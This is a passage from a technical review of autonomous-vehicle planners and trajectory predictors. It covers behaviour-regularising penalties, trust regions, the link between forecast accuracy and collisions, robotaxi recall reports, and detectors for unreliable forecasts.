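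The penalty also pulls the plan towards the human driver's path, which is already known to be safe because the human got through each scene without a collision and the replayed cars are the same ones the human avoided. The predictor's forecast for the ego vehicle is meant to match that path, so a planner that follows it closely should avoid most collisions even if it ignores the forecasts for other cars. To test this, researchers could keep the penalty but replace those other forecasts with a crude assumption, such as constant speed and heading. If collisions still fell to zero, better forecasts of the other cars couldn't be the reason.

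A third possibility is that the penalty simply made the car drive more smoothly. Average sideways acceleration fell by more than half in all four scenes as λ rose from 0 to 75, and in Crossing 2 it fell from 2.1 to 0.3 metres per second squared. The planner builds its plans from random noise, and a penalty on departing from any sensible path would suppress the more erratic plans. If this explanation is right, a stronger penalty on sharp steering should work nearly as well without using the predictor.

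The most direct test would be to measure forecast error during the runs, which the paper doesn't report. If the hypothesis is right, errors were larger at λ = 0 than at λ = 75, and forecasts made before a collision tended to wrongly predict that other drivers would yield. If the smoothness explanation or the one based on the human's safe path is right, errors could be the same at both settings. Even this measurement would be ambiguous in replayed traffic, which doesn't react to the planner. A forecast of yielding that would have been right on a real road counts as an error in replay, and the assertive planner would produce more of these errors.

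All these explanations could be partly true. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty prevents crashes with replayed traffic, but we can't tell from it how much of the improvement would carry over to drivers who react.

### Robots that share a predictor

The same penalty also helped in tests without any recorded traffic, including one set where simulated robots had to swap places without colliding. Each robot used the same predictor, a solver that calculates how a group of robots could best avoid one another. The robots' main problem was agreeing whether to pass on the left or the right. In the simplest version, raising λ from 0 to 5 cut the average change in a robot's plan from one moment to the next by about three-quarters. Safety violations fell from one or two per task to none over 50 runs, but that change is too small to mean much.

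Two simulated traffic scenes gave clearer results. Without the penalty, the vehicles deadlocked in 30.0 percent of runs at a T-junction and 73.3 percent at a lane merge. According to Chiva Gil and colleagues, when both cars hesitate, the predictor forecasts that each will keep hesitating, so neither moves. At λ = 2.5 the deadlocks disappeared from both scenes, and the average distance travelled rose from 30.2 to 51.2 metres at the junction and from 46.9 to 75.8 metres at the merge. The thesis version of the study repeated the test with a different planner, which chooses from a grid of smooth paths along the road. Deadlocks fell from 63.3 to 10.0 percent at the junction and from 86.6 percent to zero at the merge, and at λ = 5 there were none in either scene.

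These results avoid the problems of log replay and show that a predictable vehicle can also be faster. But they depend on all the vehicles using the same predictor and the same penalty. If the predictor forecasts that the merging car will give way, the merging car is penalised for doing anything else, which makes the forecast come true. The penalty doesn't apply to human drivers, such as those at a roundabout. Chiva Gil and colleagues call the effect a "soft social convention" and suggest that it could work in a warehouse, or among self-driving cars if manufacturers agreed on a common predictor.

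A strong penalty can also keep a robot following a mistaken forecast. In a simpler test, a robot had to reach one of two goals, but the forecast initially gave a 70 percent chance that it was heading for the other. At λ = 20 and λ = 40, the robot never reached its goal. Each step towards the wrong goal made the forecast more certain, which increased the penalty for turning away at the next step. A car waiting at a roundabout could get stuck in the same way if each second of waiting raised the predicted probability that it would keep waiting.

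The thesis tries to solve this by updating the forecast at every step of each candidate plan. The planner can then account for how an early, surprising move towards its real goal will make its later moves less surprising. When the later steps were weighted more heavily, the robot signalled its intention early. But a planner that evaluates 800 candidates of 20 steps each would need 16,000 forecasts per cycle, which Chiva Gil and colleagues consider too slow for real driving.

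### Staying close to the plan that the forecast assumed

A planner can also stay close to the plan its forecast was based on, rather than to human driving. An ego-conditioned forecast is made for one particular plan and may no longer apply if the planner changes that plan. A *trust region* is a limit on how far an optimiser may move from the point where its information is reliable.

*INTERACT*, by Distelzweig and colleagues, builds a planner around this idea. It first generates a range of manoeuvres from the map, such as following the lane or merging early or late at various speeds, and keeps five that differ as much as possible. It calls these *anchors*. The predictor forecasts how the other vehicles will react to each anchor, and the planner then tries to improve each anchor against its own forecast. Over ten rounds it tests 24 variations per round, which makes 1,200 candidates for five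 sets of forecasts. The quantity it maximises is

score of the plan − λ · (average distance between the plan and its anchor)

The paper assumes that other drivers respond mainly to the intention behind a manoeuvre. If so, two slightly different versions of the same lane change should get nearly the same reaction.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested the trust region in nuPlan, whose simulated cars react to the ego vehicle. On a set of scenes chosen because an established planner did badly in them, removing the trust region raised progress by 4.0 points but lowered the score for keeping a safe time gap to a possible collision by 6.3 points. On a set of 30 lane-change scenes, the same safety score fell by 6.7 points, equivalent to two scenes. They call the plans made without the trust region overconfident. Making the trust-region penalty five times stronger than their usual setting reduced progress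 by 2.5 points in the hard scenes and did not improve safety further.

This is better evidence than the Delft experiment in one respect, because the simulated cars could yield as forecast. However, they yield more reliably than real drivers would. The safety score also counts close calls, so these figures aren't collision rates.

*INTERACT* doesn't report forecast errors either, and one of its results makes the explanation less certain. In the hard scenes, forecasts made without the ego plan worked as well as forecasts made for each anchor, with an overall score 0.14 points higher. Reactions to a specific plan can't have mattered much there, so it is odd that straying from that plan did so much harm. Perhaps the trust region mostly stops the search from exploiting errors of any kind in the forecasts or the scoring. Running the planner without a trust region, and with forecasts made without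 the plan, would help to separate the two explanations. In the lane-change scenes, forecasts made for each anchor raised the score by 4.4 points, almost entirely through better progress.

Other results from the same paper also suggest that a wider search is riskier. When the planner used the anchors without improving them, it had slightly fewer at-fault collisions in the hard scenes, but its progress fell by 7.4 points. Using more than five anchors increased at-fault collisions.

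This kind of trust region doesn't keep the car near human behaviour. An anchor can itself be an aggressive merge, and if the forecast for that merge is too optimistic, staying close to it won't help. Distelzweig and colleagues also switch the penalty off for any anchor whose forecast shows a collision. This gives the planner room to escape, but it leaves the search unrestrained in some of the most dangerous situations.

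*Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) restrains the forecasts of the other vehicles instead. Its planner adjusts the paths of the ego vehicle and the other vehicles together and, according to Chiva Gil and colleagues, tries to keep the others' paths as close as possible to the predictor's first forecast. The planner can still assume that another driver will slow down a little, but assuming that they will stop is penalised more heavily. At the roundabout, this directly limits the dangerous assumption that the other driver will stop, provided that the first forecast didn't already include it.

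### Penalising uncertainty

All these methods penalise distance from familiar behaviour. A planner could instead penalise plans whose outcome the model is unsure about, regardless of how unusual those plans are. This idea is common in *offline reinforcement learning*, where a system must learn how to act from a fixed set of recordings. Such a system faces the same problem of model exploitation as a planner that searches against a learned predictor.

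MOPO, a method from 2020, trains several models of the world and subtracts a penalty from the reward that they predict:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ · u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates how wrong the models might be about what happens after action a in state s. If u is always at least as large as the true error, and λ is large enough, a policy will on average do at least as well as its penalised prediction. In practice nobody knows the true error, so MOPO uses the largest spread that any of its models predicts. As with traffic predictors, a spread learned from recordings may stay small in situations the recordings don't cover.

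MOReL, from the same year, compares the models' predictions and ends a simulated run with a large penalty if they differ by more than a set amount. COMBO, from 2021, lowers the value it assigns to simulated actions that the recordings don't support, without estimating uncertainty.

Suppose two predictors give the circulating driver a 99 and an 85 percent chance of yielding. The average is 92 percent, so entering has an expected cost of 8 and the planner enters. The costs based on each predictor alone, 1 and 15, both differ from 8 by 7. If the planner adds even a third of that difference to the cost of entering, the total exceeds 10 and it waits. If both predictors had given 92 percent, it would have entered.

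A penalty on disagreement between models is less restrictive than a penalty on distance, because it allows an unusual plan when the models make similar predictions about the result. But models trained on the same recordings can make the same wrong prediction. At the roundabout, every model trained on the recordings would give about a 94 percent chance of yielding, so the penalty would be close to zero however many models there were. The standard tests of these methods mostly use simulated robots that walk or run, so they don't show how well such penalties would work with other drivers.

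### Caution, lost progress and inherited habits

Staying close to familiar behaviour often reduces progress. In Crossing 2, the ego vehicle travelled 27 percent less distance at λ = 75 than with no penalty, and 51 percent less at λ = 120. Some of this reduction comes from avoiding crashes, since the unpenalised planner covered ground by driving into gaps that didn't exist. But in Intersection and Emergency, the ego vehicle travelled slightly further at λ = 75 than with no penalty.

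There is no obvious way to choose λ in advance. The robots that swapped places needed values of 2.5 to 5, while the Waymo planner needed 75, because the right value depends on the size of the other cost terms. Chiva Gil and colleagues recommend tuning λ by experiment for each planner and predictor, and suggest that future planners could adjust it during an interaction. A team that tunes λ against replayed traffic may set it too high, because replayed vehicles don't react to the planner and every attempt to make them yield scores badly.

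Setting λ too high can be dangerous as well as slow. In Crossing 2, collisions returned at λ = 120, even though the car was closer to the human path on average than at any other setting. The distance travelled also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.0 metres, compared with 1.4 metres at λ = 75. The paper doesn't explain this.

One possible cause is the cost function that the thesis describes. Its safety term grows steadily as the car comes within a minimum distance of another road user, but stops growing once they touch. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the departure from the forecast and has no upper limit. If a car brakes at 6 metres per second squared for one second, it will be 3 metres behind where it would have been at constant speed. If the forecast expected constant speed, the divergence is nine times as large as for a departure of one metre.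 With a large enough λ, the planner would choose a plan that ends in a collision over one that brakes unexpectedly. A planner that treated avoiding collisions as a fixed requirement, and applied the penalty only to plans that meet it, would not have this problem.

Familiar behaviour and cautious behaviour aren't always the same. Binny and Dixit (2025) point out in *Who Moved My Distribution?* that when a vehicle changes its behaviour to allow for uncertain forecasts, the people around it respond to the change, so their behaviour no longer matches the training data. A car that stops whenever a forecast is uncertain may differ as much from the recorded driving as one that forces its way into traffic, and drivers behind it may react in ways that are rare in the training data.

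The penalty also favours whatever the recorded drivers did, including following too closely or driving too fast. If most people in the data roll slowly through a stop sign, the penalty discourages a full stop. Distelzweig and colleagues note that planners trained on human demonstrations reproduce the patterns of ordinary driving, in which cars mostly stay in their lane and difficult interactions are rare. In interactive scenes, the plans these systems propose do worse than simply following the lane. A penalty that pulls every plan towards driving the predictor rates as likely could similarly discourage rare but useful manoeuvres, such as changing lanes in dense traffic when there is a real gap.

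## How much of the collision risk comes from bad forecasts?

The penalty in the Delft experiment may have stopped the collisions without improving any forecasts, so we can't assume that bad forecasts caused those collisions. Experiments that change only the forecasts have had very different results. In one simulator, replacing a leading learned predictor with a very crude one eliminated about 90% of collisions. In another, several planners drove no better with perfect forecasts than with their own. Robotaxi companies have cited a wrong forecast in their accounts of five collisions on public roads, but those accounts don't show that the planner's own behaviour had pushed the predictor off its training data.

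### When the correction comes too late

A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 8.3 metres to stop (its speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate). Suppose its path crosses another car's path 15 metres ahead, and its planner relies on a wrong forecast that the other car will yield. The car must start braking within about two-thirds of a second to stop before the crossing point. If the planner detects the mistake after 0.3 seconds, the car has covered 3 metres and can stop with 3.7 metres to spare. If detection takes a full second, only 5 metres are left, and the car reaches the crossing point at about 6.3 metres per second despite braking all the way. A separate collision monitor could brake without waiting for the planner, but it would have the same time limit.

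A planner that replans ten times a second gets six new forecasts in 0.6 seconds. If each one had an independent 50 percent chance of repeating the mistake, all six would repeat it less than 2 percent of the time. Frequent replanning therefore corrects many errors, but only if new observations show that the forecast was wrong.

At the roundabout, that evidence arrives late. From 8 metres per second, the circulating car needs only 10.7 of its 24 metres to stop if its driver brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, so the driver can wait 1.7 seconds before braking. Until then, a driver who is going to yield may look the same as one who isn't. If the ego vehicle pulls away at 2 metres per second squared, it is nearly 3 metres past the line by then. It can stop within another metre, but it will be in the circulating car's lane. That car's driver can still prevent a crash by braking at 6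 metres per second squared, but must start braking within about two-thirds of a second.

Most wrong forecasts don't lead to a collision, because the plan doesn't depend on them, the planner corrects them in time, or the other driver makes up for the mistake. The average forecast error over all vehicles and moments is therefore likely to be a poor measure of collision risk.

### Forecast accuracy and driving performance

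Tran and colleagues support this by comparing predictors' accuracy on fixed data with their accuracy during simulated driving. They chose ten predictors, ranging from a rule that every vehicle keeps its speed to large neural networks, and trained them on data from SUMMIT, a simulator of dense and often disorderly city traffic. Two were too slow to use while driving, so they tested the other eight with two planners, on 50 drives of 50 metres each. The simpler planner, RVO, picks a speed that avoids the forecast paths. The other, DESPOT, searches through many possible futures and allows for uncertainty and for other road users' reactions.

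By one estimate, the dynamics gap accounts for 77.0 percent of the mismatch between accuracy on fixed data and driving performance with the RVO planner, and 70.3 percent with DESPOT. These percentages describe changes in a correlation coefficient, not shares of collisions. If smaller errors always went with better driving, the correlation between error and performance would be close to −1. When errors were measured on fixed data, the correlation was 1.00 above −1 with RVO and 1.65 above with DESPOT, which implies values of about 0 and +0.65. Measuring the errors during the drive lowered the correlation by 0.77 and 1.16, which implies values of about −0.77 and −0.51.

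Scoring each predictor on the best of several forecast paths also reduced the shortfall, recovering 0.70 with RVO and 0.45 with DESPOT. The contributions overlap and add up to more than 100 percent, so the 77 percent for the dynamics gap doesn't mean that everything else accounts for only 23 percent.

The results are also limited evidence about crashes. Driving performance is an average of safety, speed and smoothness, and the safety part counts the moments the ego vehicle spends within a metre of someone rather than collisions, because DESPOT rarely hit anything. Eight predictors is also a small sample for a correlation. Causation could run partly the other way, since a car that drives smoothly may make the traffic around it easier to forecast.

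A larger study, *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025), found an even weaker link. It tested three learned predictors with one planner on 9,059 scenes from nuScenes and, for each predictor, compared forecast accuracy with how well the car drove. The correlation between accuracy and overall performance was between −0.34 and −0.40, so the car tended to drive better when the forecasts were worse. Speed might explain this, because errors in metres grow when traffic moves fast, and fast progress raises the performance score. For collisions alone, the correlation with accuracy was between 0.02 and 0.12, so average accuracy was almost useless for identifying dangerous scenes.

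Da and colleagues propose a score that changes with the scene:

score = P_c · D + (1 − P_c) · (−E)

Here P_c is a separate network's estimate of the probability that the scene is critical, D measures the area over which the forecast positions spread, and E is the average position error. The score mostly rewards accuracy on a quiet motorway and coverage of several possible futures at a busy junction. Its correlation with driving performance was only between 0.18 and 0.27 for the three predictors, so even the highest accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in performance.

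Spread alone did not reliably predict performance. Its correlation with performance was about −0.59 for two of the predictors and +0.61 for the third. A predictor can also increase its spread by scattering paths where no driver would go. At the roundabout, the planner needs a predicted path in which the circulating car keeps its speed, and that path needs enough probability to affect the decision. A large spread doesn't guarantee this.

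### The cost of a slow forecast

DESPOT compares many possible futures for each plan, which takes many forecasts, so a slow predictor limits how much it can search. Tran and colleagues measured this effect by slowing down the simulated world, which gave the planner more time to search. The table shows DESPOT's driving performance with four of the predictors, where higher is better.

| Predictor | Time per forecast | Real time | 10 times as long | 30 times as long |
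|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| LSTM | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Social KNN | 0.248 s | 0.530 | 0.633 | 0.677 |

In real time, the planner did much worse with HiVT, a modern neural network, than with the assumption that everyone keeps their current velocity. When it had 30 times as long to plan, it did almost as well with HiVT as with that assumption. The network was the same in both tests, so most of its disadvantage in real time came from being slow.

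Delay also uses up stopping distance. In the earlier example, the car could travel only 6.7 metres before it had to brake. Waiting a quarter of a second for one Social KNN forecast would use 2.5 of those metres. A crash after such a delay might look like a prediction failure, even if the forecast was correct when it arrived.

### A crude predictor with fewer collisions

*P4P* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of forecasts more directly, by changing the predictor and keeping the planner fixed. The experiments started from roughly 6,200 recorded Waymo scenes in which two road users' paths crossed and neither traffic lights nor one vehicle blocking another settled who went first. A simulator then continued each scene with reactive road users. The planner followed its route at the speed limit and slowed down if any of six forecast paths collided with its plan.

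In the table, "conflicts found" is the share of real path crossings that appeared in at least one of the six forecasts. TNT and DenseTNT were leading learned predictors at the time.

| Predictor | Error at end of best path | Conflicts found | Runs with a collision | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNT | 16.0 m | 23.5% | 14.1% | 24.6 m |
| DenseTNT | 3.7 m | 22.1% | 12.5% | 21.6 m |
| Constant velocity | 17.3 m | 75.4% | 1.3% | 24.5 m |
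| P4P, no forecasts of yielding | 16.9 m | 89.3% | 1.6% | 24.6 m |
| P4P | 15.7 m | 97.1% | 1.4% | 24.8 m |

DenseTNT's final predicted positions were about five times closer to the true positions than those of the constant-velocity forecasts, but the planner collided almost ten times as often with DenseTNT. DenseTNT missed more than three-quarters of the conflicts. Since only the predictor changed, bad forecasts must account for most of the collisions with TNT and DenseTNT in this test.

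A constant-velocity predictor never forecasts that an approaching driver will brake, so a planner that uses it can't become overconfident about yielding. But forecasting that others will yield doesn't always increase collisions. P4P also starts by assuming constant speed, but along the lanes on the map. It then uses a small network to predict whether each conflicting road user will yield, and slows the forecast paths of those predicted to yield. Adding this step slightly increased progress without increasing collisions. The network's predictions were right 89 percent of the time, although another accuracy score suggests they were much worse for the rarer outcome.

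The planner brakes so weakly that a missed conflict probably leads to a collision more often than it would with a real car. It slows at 0.75 metres per second squared, or at 1.5 if the crossing point is less than 2 metres away. Even at the higher rate, it would need 33 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. A real car could brake four times as hard and avoid many of the collisions that happen here when the planner corrects late.

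The simulated traffic may also favour the simple predictors. Its vehicles follow routes along the lanes, much as P4P assumes, while TNT and DenseTNT learned from the less regular movements of real people. Sun and colleagues blame noisy and off-distribution inputs for the learned predictors' failures, but they don't measure the two effects separately. In one of their examples, both networks miss the left turn of a cyclist whose recorded track is noisy. The simulator or the tracking could have caused much of the shift, and this planner isn't particularly assertive. So although the experiment is good evidence that bad forecasts can cause collisions, it only weakly supports the idea that planners cause those forecasts.

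### Planners with perfect forecasts

Distelzweig and colleagues made the opposite change in nuPlan, giving planners the true future movements of the ten nearest road users. They took these movements from the recording in replayed traffic, and in reactive traffic they calculated how nuPlan's simulated drivers would respond to the ego vehicle's plan. They also ran every planner without forecasts.

The table gives overall scores out of 100 in reactive traffic for three planners that combine prediction and planning. The ordinary set has 1,118 scenes. The hard set has 80, with situations such as parked vehicles, people stepping into the road and lane changes in dense traffic.

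| Planner | Scenes | Own forecasts | Perfect forecasts | No forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | Ordinary | 68.2 | 64.0 | 54.8 |
| DTPP | Hard | 37.3 | 25.1 | 21.7 |
| DIPP | Ordinary | 77.7 | 79.0 | 56.9 |
| DIPP | Hard | 21.3 | 12.9 | 13.1 |
| GameFormer with DIPP | Ordinary | 81.0 | 81.2 | 51.1 |
| GameFormer with DIPP | Hard | 21.3 | 19.0 | 13.2 |

In one scene, the ego vehicle approached a junction while a pedestrian was crossing. DTPP chose a path that hit the pedestrian when it was given perfect forecasts, but avoided the collision when it used its own forecasts, which were inaccurate and unrealistic.

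One possible explanation is that DTPP learned to score plans using its own network's forecasts. Its scoring could have adapted to the usual errors in those forecasts, so perfect forecasts would be an unfamiliar input. Distelzweig and colleagues don't test this, but they consider whether the simulated drivers were too unlike real ones. Unrealistic drivers can't be the whole explanation, because perfect forecasts didn't help DTPP in replayed traffic either.

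The overall score can also fall while safety improves. With perfect forecasts, DTPP's score on the hard scenes fell by 12 points, but its subscores for collisions and time to a possible collision improved significantly, so bad forecasts must have caused at least some of its collisions there. DIPP's collision scores got worse on the same scenes. Testing a planner with perfect forecasts can only show how many collisions come from forecast errors if the planner uses those forecasts well, and most of these planners apparently don't.

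PDM-Closed, a simpler planner that assumes everyone else keeps a constant velocity, gives clearer evidence about ordinary traffic. In replayed traffic, it scored 41.1 with no forecasts, 92.8 with that assumption and 93.8 with perfect forecasts, so a crude forecast gave almost all the benefit. However, these scenes involve little interaction, and the score is an average over more than a thousand of them, so a forced entry could go wrong without changing it much.

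### Correcting forecasts inside a driving network

In some newer systems, a single network takes in the scene and directly outputs the ego vehicle's next action. These systems have no separate predictor, so researchers can't simply replace the forecasts. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked for forecasts in such a network's internal signals. They trained a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier, to use those signals to predict where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later. Another probe did the same for the ego vehicle's planned position.

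Jeon and colleagues studied a network that imitates recorded drivers, one that learned by trial and error in simulation, and a predictor for groups of vehicles. In near-collisions, information about the dangerous vehicle often became clear in the signals too late. With more training data, the networks got better at ignoring distant vehicles but still didn't reliably identify the most dangerous ones. The networks also drove worse when other vehicles were removed at random, apparently because they were relying on vehicles that shouldn't have mattered.

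The researchers then altered the network's internal signals to correct a wrong forecast and checked whether the ego plan changed. In one example, the ego vehicle was supposed to go straight while another car drove alongside on its left. The network's forecast for that car was wrong, and the decoded ego plan curved away from the straight path. When they corrected the forecast, the plan straightened out.

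Jeon and colleagues report that corrections of this kind often made the plan safer. They changed the forecast and observed the effect on the plan, which is more direct evidence than a correlation. But the improvement was in a plan decoded from the network's signals, not a measured drop in crashes. Altering the signals might also have changed other information that the network uses. The result suggests that forecast errors contribute to bad plans in these networks, but it doesn't establish how many collisions they cause.

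### Crashes that companies attribute to a wrong forecast

In the United States, companies file recall reports about safety defects with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even when the remedy is a software update they have already installed. In at least four of these reports, covering five collisions, the companies describe a wrong forecast of another vehicle's movement.

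The case closest to the problem of overconfidence is an April 2025 crash in Las Vegas, in which an empty Zoox robotaxi hit a passenger car. According to Carrier Management (2025), the robotaxi predicted that the car would keep moving forward, so it slowed and steered right. The car instead stopped in the shoulder lane to let the robotaxi pass. The robotaxi braked hard but too late to avoid the collision.

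NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the defect in Zoox's vehicles to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that can occur above 40 miles per hour when another vehicle approaches slowly from the side and then stops. At 40 miles per hour, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 27 metres to stop, and each second of delay adds another 18. Zoox had updated its driverless fleet by April 17.

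In this case the model predicted too little yielding. The robotaxi was presumably steering towards the space that the other car was about to leave, and they crashed because the other driver gave way. That driver may well have stopped because the robotaxi was coming, a reaction that a forecast made without the ego plan could easily miss. By steering right, the planner helped turn the error into a crash. But slowing down and steering around an emerging car is fairly ordinary driving, so there is no clear sign that the planner had left the training data. A single crash also can't show that the predictor's probabilities were miscalibrated.

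Cruise, another robotaxi company, had a more complicated crash in San Francisco in June 2022. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), a Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic while another vehicle approached at about 40 miles per hour in a right-turn lane with a limit of 25. The Cruise car predicted that this vehicle would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked in the middle of the junction. The other vehicle then left the turn lane, went straight on and hit the back of the Cruise car.

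The other driver's behaviour was the obvious source of the shift, and the police put most of the fault on that driver in their report. The planner also contributed by stopping the car where the other vehicle then hit it. The other driver might have changed direction because the Cruise car had stopped, although this isn't in the report. Cruise later concluded that its updated software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision.

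In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), Cruise says it agreed to file a recall notice after NHTSA suggested this as the way to inform the public. But NHTSA said the law required the filing (Euronews, 2022). The decision to file a recall can therefore depend on discussions between a company and the regulator, as well as on the crash itself.

In the other two cases, an unusual vehicle was the main problem. In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop, but then the rear section hid the front one. The software predicted the rear section's motion as if the hidden front were still moving forward and pulling it along, even as the bus slowed down, so the car braked too late. Cruise traced the fault to a software release from that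 January, and such buses had been running on those streets before then.

In December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup truck backwards through Phoenix, with the pickup at an angle and sticking out into the next lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) says that a Waymo car hit the pickup, and a second Waymo car did the same several minutes later. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt. In a statement quoted in Silicon Republic's *Waymo issues software recall after two cars hit the same truck*, the company blamed the wrong forecast on a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. Waymo (2024) says it began installing a fix nine days after the collisions.

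In the second contact, another car with the same software met the same strange object and made the same mistake, so the error was probably systematic. Replanning may not have helped, because a new forecast every tenth of a second offers little protection if each one repeats the error. Nothing in the report suggests that unusual driving by the Waymo cars caused the error.

Too much caution can also cause collisions. NHTSA found that hard braking by Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, such as motorcyclists, three of which caused injuries. Zoox said in a March 2025 recall that its software might have reacted over-cautiously. Overly pessimistic forecasts could cause this kind of braking, but so could a planner that overreacts to accurate ones.

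More recent recalls involved other faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) covers Zoox vehicles that crossed lane lines unnecessarily near intersections. In May 2026, Waymo recalled software that could let its cars drive into standing water (NHTSA, 2026), and a June notice covers Waymo cars that could enter closed motorway construction zones (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers Zoox software that might not detect heavy smoke. Wrong forecasts of other vehicles' movements are therefore only one of several reasons for robotaxi recalls.

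### What recall reports can't show

The two Cruise reports and the Waymo report describe a defect but don't report its cause. They don't give the probability of the forecast that failed, the other plans the planner considered, or how often anything similar appeared in the training data. Without that information, an outsider can't tell an overconfident forecast from a reasonable forecast that a planner trusted too much. The line between prediction and perception is also unclear. The software's forecast for the bus depended on its estimate of where the hidden front section was, so a company could reasonably have called the failure a tracking error.

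Recall reports also rarely include how often a situation occurs without a crash. Cruise's 2022 report is an exception, with one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. One crash is too few for a good estimate of the rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from one in 22,000 turns to one in several million. Many of those turns probably had no oncoming vehicle nearby, so the figure also doesn't show how often the forecasts were wrong.

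The records are least informative about the error that matters most at the roundabout, which is wrongly expecting another driver to yield. If a robotaxi pulls out because of this error, the other driver will often brake hard and prevent the crash. The forecast was wrong about the driver's intention, but because the robotaxi got through, there may be nothing to report. Recall reports could therefore contain very few of these forced entries even if they were common. To find them, investigators would need the vehicles' own logs, including the forecast for each plan the planner considered and how hard the people around the vehicle had to brake.

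## How can a vehicle notice that its forecasts are unreliable, and what can it do then?

A vehicle could check its forecasts while it drives and change its plan when they look doubtful. Researchers have tried several kinds of detector for this, but the most dependable ones mostly raise the alarm after another road user has already done something unexpected. Detectors that can warn earlier tend to miss many dangerous plans or raise many false alarms.

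How early a detector can warn depends on what it checks. Some detectors check only the observed scene, meaning the map and everyone's recent movements. They could warn in advance about a strange object, such as a pickup truck travelling backwards behind a tow truck. But at the roundabout, the scene is ordinary while the ego vehicle waits at the line, and it becomes unusual only once the vehicle moves into the lane. A detector therefore has to check the candidate plan to warn before the vehicle commits to a forced entry.

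Most papers evaluate detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50 percent, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 100 percent. AUROC doesn't reflect how rare bad cases are, so when they are rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms.

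### Disagreement between models

Disagreement between models trained on the same recordings can serve as a warning as well as a penalty. Filos and colleagues proposed an early example, robust imitative planning, in 2020. *REDOUBT*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, describes the method as using disagreement among predicted trajectories to detect a possible shift.

Later tests were discouraging. *Forecasting the Past* gives results for four versions of robust imitative planning on a dataset whose test scenes include new cities and weather. Their AUROC was between 51 and 53 percent, where 50 percent is chance level, and versions with five models did no better than versions with one.

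*On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* trained five copies of a predictor that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training examples, then measured how far apart their forecast end points were. The copies sometimes agreed on the same wrong forecast, perhaps because the training procedure leads them to similar solutions. The results also depended heavily on the measure of disagreement.

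### Unfamiliar motion

*Forecasting the Past* proposes a detector that examines recent motion. A predictor's error would be a natural warning sign, but nobody can calculate it until the future has happened. The detector therefore makes a forecast about the past. It splits a road user's recent path into two halves, forecasts the second half from the first, and compares the result with what the road user did. Its score is

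S = ‖∇ₕ L_past‖

where L_past is the loss on this small forecasting task and h is the input to the last layer of the network that makes the forecast. The gradient ∇ₕ measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in h. A large gradient means that the network would have to change its internal description of the scene a lot to fit the observed motion. The original predictor stays as it was, and the check takes 3 or 4 milliseconds.

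On the dataset with new cities and weather, the gradient had an AUROC of 71 percent, compared with 51 percent for the loss itself. The researchers also removed right turns, left turns or fast driving from another predictor's training data, and the detector identified the missing kind of driving with an AUROC of 70 to 79 percent. However, the unfamiliar paths in that test often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, so an alarm set to go off at large gradients would have tended to flag the wrong scenes. The researchers suspect that training had not converged properly after they removed so much data.

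The same detector did much better at predicting collisions in a simple traffic simulator, where the planner had learned to drive by reinforcement learning. (The abstract calls the planner a deep Q-network, but the experiments describe PPO, a different algorithm.) The researchers trained the detector on 10,000 episodes in which the planner drove safely, then tested it on 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a collision, using its score one second before impact. The AUROC was 99.9 percent for merging, 96.1 percent at an intersection and 95.8 percent at a roundabout. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce familiar motion, matched the detector for merging but reached only 64.3 percent at the intersection.

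The paper gives no false-alarm rate, and half of its test episodes ended in a collision, far more than in real traffic. One second is also very short notice. A car moving at 12 metres per second travels 12 metres in that time, which is exactly the distance it needs to stop when braking at 6 metres per second squared. At higher speeds, braking at that rate could only reduce the force of the impact.

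A detector of this kind can also miss failures that begin with ordinary motion. *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* tested a network trained to distinguish real recent motion from artificial motion. The network missed many of the predictor's failures on unfamiliar roundabout exits because the vehicles' recent motion still looked normal.

### A learned estimate of collision risk

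Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built RiskMonitor, a detector that examines the plan. They worked with end-to-end planners, in which one network turns camera images into a planned path and also forecasts other road users' movements. Training such a planner usually includes a *collision loss*, which is positive when the plan comes too close to where another road user actually went. RiskMonitor is a small separate network that learns to predict whether this loss will be positive, and it leaves the planner unchanged.

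One version of RiskMonitor uses only the planner's internal signals for the plan and for each road user. The other also receives the distance between the ego vehicle's planned position and each road user's forecast position at every future step. Xiong and colleagues tested both on recorded nuScenes scenes with four planners, and counted a plan as a collision if it came within a metre of any road user. The AUROC was between 82 and 88 percent for the first version and between 90 and 91 percent for the second.

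The false alarm rates look worse. Xiong and colleagues grouped consecutive alarms into events, since one dangerous situation usually sets off several in a row. The better version caught between 34 and 54 percent of the collision episodes with one false alarm every two minutes, and between 71 and 84 percent with one every 30 seconds, or 120 an hour. The test set contains only 50 minutes of driving, far too little to check whether the detector would be useful at one false alarm an hour.

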